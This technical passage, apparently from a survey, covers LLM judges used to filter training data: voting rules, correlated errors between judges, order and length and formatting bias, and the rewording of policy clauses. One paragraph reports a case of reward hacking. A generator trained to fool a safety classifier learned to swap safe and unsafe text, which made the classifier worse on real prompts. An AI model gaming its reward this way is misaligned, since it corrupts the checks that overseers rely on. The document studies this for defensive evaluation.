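When quality and judge error have equal variances, half of the top-scoring candidate's expected score advantage is error. For example, if there are 16 candidates and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score beats the average candidate's by about 2.5, but its true quality is only about 1.25 higher. With a perfect judge, the quality gain would be 1.77. Cutting the error's standard deviation to 0.5 would raise the gain to about 1.58, nearly as much as the 1.66 expected from keeping the original judge and generating 64 candidates.

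So selection with a noisy judge still improves the data, but by half as much as the scores suggest. Systematic errors can make the result much worse. In the running example, 20% of candidates violate the policy and the judge passes a tenth of those, so each candidate has a 2% chance of being a violation that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge also ranks these accepted violations above all the compliant answers, perhaps because a new dose looks more helpful than a repetition of the old one. Selecting the top-ranked of 16 independent candidates would then keep a violation for 28% of prompts, because at least one accepted violation would be among the candidates that often. With 64 candidates, it would keep a violation for 73% of prompts. With a plain pass-or-fail filter, only 2.6% of the kept answers would be violations.

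This is a worst case, but training can push a generator toward the same kind of exploitation. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, used reinforcement learning to make a generator write prompts that a safety classifier would get wrong. The reward was high whenever the classifier disagreed with the intended label. The generator soon found an easy way to earn it, which was to write unsafe text when told to write something safe, and the reverse. The classifier could be quite right about such a text and still count as wrong. After two rounds of this, a classifier trained on the output scored 0.47 on a test of real user prompts, down from 0.69 before it had seen any of the generator's examples. (The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.)

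### Rules for combining votes

Many pipelines ask several judges, or run one judge several times. Under *majority* voting, an example stays if more than half of the verdicts are passes. A *unanimous* rule can mean either that an example stays only if every judge passes it or that it is removed only if every judge fails it. *Worst-of-k* compares the lowest of k scores with the threshold, which is the same as requiring every judge to pass the example. If three judges give scores of 8, 7 and 4 and the threshold is 6, the example fails under worst-of-k and passes by majority.

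The table applies these rules to the same 1,000 candidates, using three judges that err independently, each with m = 0.1 and r = 0.05.

| An example stays if | Miss rate | False-reject rate | Kept | Violations among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single judge passes it | 10% | 5% | 780 | 2.6% |
| at least two of three pass it | 2.8% | 0.7% | 800 | 0.7% |
| all three pass it | 0.1% | 14.3% | 686 | 0.03% |
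| any of the three passes it | 27.1% | 0.01% | 854 | 6.3% |

Majority voting reduces both kinds of error. Requiring every judge to pass an example nearly eliminates misses but almost triples false rejects, and false rejects become more common as the panel grows. Nine independent judges that each correctly pass 95% of compliant examples would unanimously pass only 63% of them. Fujie (2026) proves in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that as a panel of competent, independent advisers grows, some visible disagreement becomes nearly inevitable, even while the majority becomes more reliable. A dissenting vote is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with an example.

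AICET found that majority voting helped only marginally with lenient judges like the ones in its programming test, and proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output instead. A veto makes sense when most judges pass nearly everything, because the few objections are then the only useful signal.

Ilin and colleagues used both votes and confidence levels to filter a dataset for training a safety classifier. Their generators wrote a million user queries, half intended to be safe and half unsafe. Several language models then classified each query and gave a confidence level, and the pipeline took the majority view. It discarded a query if the majority contradicted the intended label with confidence above a threshold, which the researchers don't state. It also discarded any query intended to be unsafe that the judges did not classify as unsafe, apparently at any confidence.

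That makes the filter stricter about unsafe examples than about safe ones. It removes queries that are unsafe in ways most judges overlook, although a safety classifier would probably learn more from those queries than from obvious ones. The researchers also used a filter that has no judge and keeps only generated queries that closely resemble real ones. That filter, not the voting, raised the F1 score on real user prompts from 0.55 to 0.77.

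### Why additional judges add so little

The table's low error rates depend on the judges making mistakes independently. If the three judges always made the same mistakes, every rule would give the same result as a single judge. The result can also be worse than a single judge's. Suppose all three misread the dose carve-out, and so share all 20 misses, but make their false rejects independently. Requiring all three to pass an example then keeps the 20 violations and discards 114 compliant examples instead of 40, which raises the share of violations in the kept data from 2.6% to 2.8%.

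Statisticians summarize shared errors as an effective number of judges. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, then

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would give about 2.6 effective judges.

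When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

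Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses, which is closer to how developers make preference labels. They ran five small open models with two prompts each, and the resulting ten verdicts per pair were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. On a general benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so their three verdicts were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote of these three models was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models.

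Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies helps. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from one provider. Apollo Research (2026) compared models as monitors that rate severity. It found Anthropic's models especially similar to one another and suggests mixing providers. However, its reference labels came from a pipeline of several models, so an error that most models share could have counted as a correct answer. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where adding five small models to six strong ones raised majority accuracy on the safety pairs from 67% to 71%. With only 300 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

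People share errors too, but apparently less than models do. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of up to eight models with human reviewers on 1,404 machine-learning papers. A single model agreed with the reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. Eight models together, however, scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the reviewers'.

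One remedy is to estimate the correlations and allow for them. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a statistical model that has one number for how readily each judge votes yes and another for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote yes together. Their method estimates these numbers and the true labels at the same time, from the votes alone. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an August 2026 post about the work, reports results for ten judges:

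| Task | Majority vote | Vote weighted by estimated accuracy | Allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a retrieved text | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Quality of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Kohli is much more pessimistic, and argues that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion out of about 2.2 votes' worth of information. The established methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, and a method that used the correlations helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Kohli didn't test the Amazon method, though, and a theorem by Balasubramanian and colleagues shows why the effective number isn't a strict limit. In their extreme case, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth is, so no single vote carries any information. But the judges tend to agree when the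 true answer is yes and to split when it is no, so with enough judges, how much they agree reveals the answer almost perfectly.

The method still can't detect a misreading that all the judges share, because they then vote on the violating examples just as they vote on compliant ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes and choose the voting rule. Having people review only the split votes would also miss some errors. With Kohli's panel, reviewers would have had to read 68% of the items to see about 90% of the errors, and the judges were unanimous on the remaining errors.

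### MagicSchool's monitoring judges

Rohlfs and colleagues had a problem with false alarms rather than false accepts. MagicSchool's 21 evaluators check the outputs of its finished products and flag failures for analysts, but they don't select training data. In a test on 2,482 synthetic cases, they raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Each evaluator wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the cases on average, but real failures were so rare that nearly all the flags were false.

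The team chose a judge model for each evaluator and softened many of the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass anything that was a matter of opinion. For most evaluators, they also ran the judge three to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the case. After these changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (49% precision), and caught all 570 cases in a separate set of flagrant failures.

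The improvement is too large to be an artifact, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. People checked all the later flags by hand, whereas fixed rules settled many of the earlier ones. The team also made the three changes together, so the study can't separate their effects. The flagrant failures are weak evidence about borderline ones.

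At least one of the original evaluators flagged 2,086 of the 2,482 cases, so a training filter that required an example to pass all 21 checks would have discarded 84% of them, nearly all wrongly. After the changes, it would have discarded 3%.

Copying MagicSchool's voting rule into a filter would be risky, however, because a single lenient run is enough to pass an example. If a judge catches a certain violation 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. At that rate, about 9% of the examples kept from the 1,000 candidates above would violate the policy. Rohlfs and colleagues write that the rule wouldn't suit front-line moderation.

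Five other evaluators never became precise enough to use. They had to check a response against all the instructions that applied in a conversation, including long system messages, and even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases. Their task is closer to judging an example against a whole policy than the tasks of the other 21 are. The team concluded it would do better to decide which instructions matter most and build a separate evaluator for each.

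## Experiments on answer order, length and style

When a judge compares two responses, their order in the prompt can change its verdict, and so can formatting and padding. Order doesn't affect which response follows the policy, and formatting and padding usually don't either. Several experiments have measured how often these features change verdicts.

### The swap test

To test for order effects, an experimenter shows the judge two responses, then swaps their order and asks again. In the blood-pressure example, a judge that applies the dose clause correctly picks the response that repeats 20 mg over the one that recommends 40 mg, whichever comes first. If a judge simply picks the first response, its verdict changes after the swap.

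*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of answer order. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was partly responding to the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%, but it then leaned toward the second answer. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. Training pairs can be just as similar if a developer samples both responses from the same model.

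Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether the order of answers affects AI preference labels. They had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model choose the better of two summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of the pairs, the middle one for 21%, and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

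These figures imply a minimum error rate. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which a person was confident that one summary was better. If the person was right, a judge that chooses the same position in both orders gets exactly one of the two verdicts wrong. So the smallest model, asked once per pair, would have mislabeled at least 28% of the pairs on average.

Lee and colleagues therefore averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before using them for training. Even the smallest model's labels were then useful. People preferred the trained student's summaries to the ones it wrote before this training 68% of the time when the smallest model did the labeling, and 71% of the time when the largest model did.

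Judges sometimes change their verdicts when an experimenter reruns an identical prompt, and these flips are called *jitter* here. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, and one of them still changed about 2.9% of its verdicts. A careful swap test therefore includes some plain reruns, and only the flips in excess of jitter count as order effects.

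### What order bias does to a label

A simple model shows what order bias does to training labels. Take any two responses, A and B. Let *d* be the judge's real preference for A, and let *b* be its bias toward whichever response comes first. The model uses the same S-shaped logistic function that turns reward-model scores into probabilities:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The chance that a judge picks answer A is s(d + b) when A comes first and s(d − b) when A comes second, where s is the logistic function, d is the judge's preference for A over the other answer, and b is its bias toward the first answer. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% of the time when A comes second. A judge with the same preference and no order bias would pick A 62% of the time.

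Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, which is slightly too low. The error grows with the bias. With b = 3, A wins 97% of the time when first and 8% when second, and the average is only 52%, so a moderate preference looks like almost no preference. In this model, averaging never favors the wrong response, because the two probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever d is positive. Averaging therefore does no harm if the pipeline only records which response won. The error matters more if the probability itself becomes the label, as in Constitutional AI, because the student then learns less from the pair than it should.

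A developer can remove the bias exactly by averaging the inputs to s before applying it. These inputs are *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 1.5 for the first order and −0.5 for the second. Their average is 0.5, the real preference, and s(0.5) is the unbiased 62%. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses a judge that grades medical answers against weighted written criteria, and similarly averages the difference between two answers' scores over both orders.

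The cancellation is exact only if b is the same in both orders. Log-odds also change sharply with small changes in probability near 0 and 1, where a judge's probabilities often end up after it has reasoned to a verdict. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.999 in one order and 0.10 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives A a label of 91%, while averaging the probabilities gives 55%. If the first probability were 0.99, the log-odds average would give 77%. A judge's probabilities are rarely precise enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, so averaging the probabilities is safer in such cases.

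*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a term like b for each judge from swapped pairs of summaries. It reports about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Negative values mean the judge favors the second summary. If these estimates are on the same scale as b, Claude-Haiku-4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 91% of the time.

### Averaging, discarding and random order

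The table compares four repairs on many pairs with d = 0.5 and b = 1, assuming that the judge draws its two verdicts independently.

| Repair | Calls per pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2 | Every pair stays, with a label of 60% for A |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | Every pair stays, with a label of 62% for A |
| Discard pairs with inconsistent verdicts | 2 | 42% of pairs stay, and A wins 73% of those |
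| Show each pair once, in random order | 1 | Every pair stays, and A wins 60% of them |

Discarding pairs whose winner changes with the order keeps order bias from affecting which response tends to win among the remaining pairs. A wins in both orders for 0.82 × 0.38 = 31% of all pairs, and B does for 0.18 × 0.62 = 11%. The exact ratio of the two is e^(2d), which doesn't depend on the order bias b. The bias only reduces the share of pairs kept, from 53% to 42%.

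The pairs that remain after inconsistent ones are discarded are not a random sample. Suppose the judge always picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability. Then the discarded pairs are exactly those in which its real preference is weaker than its order bias. If the dose carve-out produces many close comparisons, most of its examples may disappear from the training data, just as borderline examples do under a strict acceptance threshold. A developer who discards inconsistent pairs should count the discards for each clause.

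Randomizing the order of each pair takes half as many judge calls as judging it in both orders. It doesn't make individual labels more accurate, but it makes the errors from position bias independent of other properties of the responses. If a pipeline always puts the newer model's response second and the judge tends to prefer the second response, the labels will consistently favor the newer model. Randomizing the order spreads those errors across both models.

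*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) combines two of these repairs. Its judge sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep the preference if the two verdicts agree and otherwise pick a winner at random. If the judge always names a winner, each candidate's chance of winning is the average of its chances in the two orders. Showing the pair once in random order gives the same chance with half as many calls, so the second call is useful only if the developer handles disagreements differently, such as by discarding those pairs or sending them to a person.

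### Order bias in newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) is the most thorough recent study of repairs. It tests nine repairs on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Soumik tested judges for position bias on pairs of identical responses and allowed them to declare a tie. The bias, measured as the share of verdicts for the first response minus the share for the second, was at most 0.04 for every judge, which Soumik calls negligible. But a judge that recognizes two copies of the same text never has to make a close decision, which is where order matters most. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that their judges always called identical answers a tie, yet the same judges changed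 their verdicts on many pairs of similar answers when the order was swapped.

Soumik's results on real pairs show a larger effect of order. GPT-4o judged 400 pairs in one order and called 4% of them ties. When Soumik had it judge the pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed, ties rose to 21%. The order must have changed at least about 17% of GPT-4o's verdicts, apart from some random variation. For the other four judges, ties rose by 8 to 13 percentage points.

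A judge can favor neither position overall and still change many of its verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in twelve judges, which compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Qwen3-32B had almost no average lean, with a position score of −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet it changed 32% of its verdicts after the swap. A developer who checked only the average lean would miss this order problem.

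*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also measured each judge's average lean, the distance between the first response's win rate and 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Larger models and reasoning models leaned less, but only one of three reasoning models that the researchers expected to score below 0.05 did so.

Two other studies counted changed verdicts directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave eight judges a six-part rubric for comparing responses that contain advertising. The table lists their results alongside those of Lee and colleagues and of Mikhailov and colleagues.

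| Study | Judges | Verdicts changed by the most stable judge | Average over judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 18% | 32% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | 3 | 25% | 49% |
| *LLMAdBench* | 8 | 24% | 31% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 12 | 13% | 35% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a judge that can declare a tie has more ways to change its verdict. All the averages are much higher than the roughly 3% of jitter, although Mikhailov and colleagues ran each prompt only once and so couldn't measure jitter in their own judges. How close the responses are in quality probably matters as much as which judge compares them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's, and the same model won overall in all ten reruns in either order. Its researchers caution that a clear difference in quality could hide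 an order effect that would appear on closer pairs.

Order can also affect a judge that sees only one response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gave judges a list of criteria to score and changed the order of the list. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. A policy is a long list of clauses, so a judge that scores every clause in one call could be affected in the same way.

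### Whether swapping makes verdicts more accurate

Soumik also tested whether asking in both orders brought the judges closer to human labels. On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, agreement rose for all five judges, by 4.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 3 points or less for the others. On LLMBar, where one response in each pair is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal, agreement fell for all five judges, including a drop from 73% to 62% for GPT-4o.

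Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. On MT-Bench, four of the judges declared far fewer ties than people did, so turning inconsistent verdicts into ties often matched the human answer. Every LLMBar pair has a better response, so each of those ties counted as a mistake. Soumik concludes that developers should avoid swapping on adversarial or high-stakes data. That advice doesn't apply directly to training filters. Turning inconsistent verdicts into ties withholds a verdict, and it never gives the win to a response that the judge rejected in both orders. A filter that discards those pairs loses some correct labels but doesn't add wrong ones.

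A better prompt reduced the number of pairs that had to be withheld. Soumik's most effective fix on MT-Bench judged each pair in both orders and asked the judge to reason step by step and score five general criteria before its verdict. With this fix, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71%, the highest in the study. Claude's verdicts changed less often when the order was swapped, so its ties fell from 33% to 12%. Scoring the five criteria without the other steps made little difference to any judge, so a list of written standards isn't enough to make a judge reliable.

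### Markdown against plain prose

Formatting had a much larger effect than position in Soumik's tests. Soumik had a model write answers to 50 questions twice, once in markdown with headers and bullet points and once in plain prose with the same content. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

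Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. The judges' preference was strongest for mathematics, coding and factual questions, where structure helps most, and weak or absent for creative writing. To check whether it was justified, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests a real bias, but only two people took part, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

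Both responses had the same content, so these figures show how judges break ties, not whether bullet points would lead a judge to pass a response that breaks a rule. The preference could still skew a training set, because formatting can correlate with whether a response helps or refuses. Helpful answers often contain lists, while refusals are often a short paragraph of prose. When a judge finds a refusal and a helpful answer about equally compliant, a preference for lists could lead it to choose the helpful answer, regardless of which one the policy's writers wanted.

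Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the style score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Converting both responses to plain text before judging is a more direct remedy, if no policy clause concerns formatting.

### Padding and useful content

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that favors them may be choosing the better answers. In the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, and human annotators chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response at nearly the same rate when the two lengths were similar, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that content varied along with length, so the figures can't isolate the effect of length.

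Experimenters can separate length from quality by adding words that contribute nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warned that training on AI preference labels with this bias could lead to the overlong answers that Lambert describes.

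Later experimenters pad the whole answer and pair it with the original to make an *expansion pair*. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives a typical instruction, to add relevant but redundant sentences without introducing new information or changing the style. An unbiased judge should call the two a tie, or perhaps prefer the original.

Soumik used a *truncation control* to test whether a judge that ignores length also ignores missing content, which an expansion pair can't show. The judge compares a full answer, averaging 485 words, with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, and should prefer the full one. The table gives the results for both tests. The expansion score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The combined prompt is the repair with both orders, reasoning and criteria.

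| Judge | Expansion score, simple prompt | Expansion score, combined prompt | Full answer preferred to truncated one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, three judges favored the padded answer and GPT-4o was neutral. Claude favored the shorter answer by a net 6 pairs out of 50, which could be due to chance. All five judges identified the complete answer nearly every time, so content affected every judge's choices.

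With the combined prompt, all five judges favored the longer answer. That prompt raised agreement with people on MT-Bench more than any other repair, but it also made four of the five judges more favorable to padding. Soumik suggests that asking for more elaborate judgments may make longer answers seem more thorough. The result of a length test therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a developer has to repeat the test when the prompt changes. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

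An experimenter who has correct labels can measure length bias without padding answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of +0.20. A judge could choose longer answers most of the time and still score zero if the longer answers were correct most of the time.

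### Length-controlled scoring

It is also possible to leave the answers alone and correct for length afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

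The model term represents how good the model is, and the instruction term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and calculate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

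Before the correction, a developer could raise a model's score just by telling it to write more. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the ranking by human users of Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

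A developer could exploit a correction like this by shortening the answers on which a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and restore the lost points. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by penalizing large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

The method corrects a model's average score over hundreds of comparisons, but a training pipeline needs a label for each pair. A developer could subtract the estimated length effect from each label's log-odds, but this assumes that the extra length is worthless in every pair. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes later work that found longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. That work proposed comparing responses of matched length instead.

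### When a rule asks for a longer or shorter answer

Judging against a policy adds a difficulty that these experiments mostly avoid, because a clause can make length part of compliance. Suppose the policy in the blood-pressure example also contains this invented clause:

> If a user reports that a treatment is not working, tell them to contact their doctor.

One response only repeats the prescribed 20 mg dose. A second also says the user should call the doctor because the readings are still high. The second response is longer, and a judge should prefer it because it is the only one that complies with the policy.

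Length control would weaken this correct label. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the longer response are 1.2, and an earlier regression found that a length difference of this size usually adds 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.4, which lowers the label from 77% to 60%. The opposite happens with a rule that asks for brevity, such as the one-haiku limit in Guo and Wolfe's example, where a judge applies the rule by picking the shorter response.

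Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, come closest to testing length bias in a judge that applies written behavior rules. They trained models to draft an answer, critique it against a set of principles in the prompt, and revise it. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the results with those of untrained models prompted to follow the same steps. It was told to consider only conformity to the principles and not to reward length "unless the constitution itself requires that".

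The trained models' final answers were about twice as long on average as the prompted models', and the judge usually preferred them. Some of the extra length was clearly useful, because a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative has to be longer than a blunt one. Of the trained models' refusals, 91% suggested an alternative that followed from the principles, compared with 73% for the prompted models.

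To check for length bias, Bell and colleagues looked at pairs in which both models had revised their drafts and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter. They conclude that win rates stayed largely the same, but the rates fell somewhat for all three models with enough pairs to analyze, from 83% to 76%, 77% to 73%, and 55% to 45%. Two other models had only 9 and 11 such pairs and were too small to analyze. With only 62 to 80 pairs for each of the three models, the drops could be due to chance, or length could explain a modest part of the judge's preference. The pairs are also unusual, since the trained model rarely wrote the shorter answer.

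Most of the figures on order, length and style come from judges asked which response is better in general, and they may not hold for judges that apply a policy. When one response clearly violates the policy, the judge has a strong reason to prefer the other, so order and formatting should matter less. When the case involves an exception and the judge may be unsure what the rule permits, they could matter as much as in general judging, or more. Written criteria alone don't seem to prevent order effects, since the judges in *LLMAdBench* had a rubric and still changed 31% of their verdicts when the order changed.

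Ties are probably a bigger problem when judges grade against a policy. In *PRIMEAPE*'s safety comparisons, human annotators called 94.6% of the pairs ties because neither response was more harmful. The judges declared far fewer ties, and on safety in Yoruba, three of them agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. Policy judges will often face such ties, for example between a response that repeats the prescribed dose and one that refuses to. *PRIMEAPE*'s annotation guidelines excluded refusals, so its results don't show which of those two responses a judge would choose.

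Some judge prompts don't allow a tie. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt in which the judge receives a constitution and two responses and must reply with only "A" or "B". If both responses follow the constitution equally well, their order, length or formatting may decide the label.

A developer can adapt the length tests to a particular policy by using its clauses to decide what to add and remove. For the invented clause about contacting a doctor, the developer would take compliant responses and delete the sentence the clause requires. The judge should prefer the original, longer version. The developer would then replace the deleted sentence with one of the same length that only repeats the dose, and compare this version with the shortened one. Neither complies, so the judge should call them a tie. If it prefers the longer response in both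 tests, it is rewarding length and may not be detecting the missing advice.

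## Experiments that reword exceptions and qualifiers in the rules

A judge can be swayed by the order, length or style of the responses, but it can also misread the policy text, particularly the words that limit a clause, such as exceptions, conditions and qualifiers.

### Five ways to misread a clause

The dose clause forbids the assistant from recommending a dose of a prescription medicine, "except to repeat what the user says their doctor prescribed". The table shows five ways to misread it. The last row applies to a softer version of the clause, which says the assistant "should avoid" recommending a dose.

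| Misreading | Response | The judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the carve-out | Repeats the 20 mg that the user's doctor prescribed | False reject |
| Stretching the carve-out | Recommends 40 mg of the medicine that the doctor prescribed at 20 mg | False accept |
| Applying the carve-out when its condition is unmet | Tells a user to take 20 mg because the user's sister takes 20 mg | False accept |
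| Dropping a scope qualifier | Recommends a dose of an ordinary painkiller sold without a prescription | False reject |
| Reading "should avoid" as "must not" | Gives the usual dose from the official leaflet to a user who has lost the label and can't reach a doctor or pharmacist | False reject, if the circumstances justify the answer |

When a judge stretches the exception, the user has a prescription, but the judge allows more than the prescribed dose. If no doctor has prescribed the user anything, the condition is unmet and the exception doesn't apply.

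The same judge can make several of these mistakes. If it wrongly rejects some repeated doses and wrongly accepts about as many new ones, its pass rate on the clause will look normal.

### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) directly tests whether the wording of a policy affects verdicts. The judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The main policy lists six kinds of unsafe conduct, including sharing user data beyond what the user authorized and failing to refuse a clearly unethical request when refusal is feasible.

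The researchers kept each record fixed and had a model reword the policy in five ways. They illustrate the rewordings with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

Three of the rewordings were meant to preserve the meaning. One changed the grammar, for example by using the passive voice. Another used synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions to the front, so that the clause first allows sharing with verified authorization and then forbids sharing without it.

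The other two rewordings changed the meaning slightly. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe conduct before unsafe conduct, which could affect the verdict when the evidence is unclear.

Three annotators compared original and reworded policies on six points:

- how strong the obligation is
- what conduct it covers
- what exceptions it has
- who has to justify an action
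- which verdict applies when the evidence is unclear
- how serious a risk has to be

A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% of the rewordings meant to be equivalent passed the first time, and the researchers replaced the others with new rewordings until all of them passed. If the annotators were right, a judge should give the same verdict under both wordings.

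### Excess flips

To measure jitter (flips on plain reruns), Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times at temperature 0 and compared the verdicts in pairs. If the verdicts are safe, safe and unsafe, two of the three pairs differ. The average over all examples is the jitter rate, and

excess flips = share of verdicts that flip after rewording − jitter rate

Subtracting the jitter rate from the flip rate can reverse a comparison between judges. Across the three equivalent rewordings, GPT-5.4-mini flipped about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped about 4.3%. But GPT-5.4-mini had a jitter rate of 6.8%, compared with 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This leaves an excess flip rate of 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

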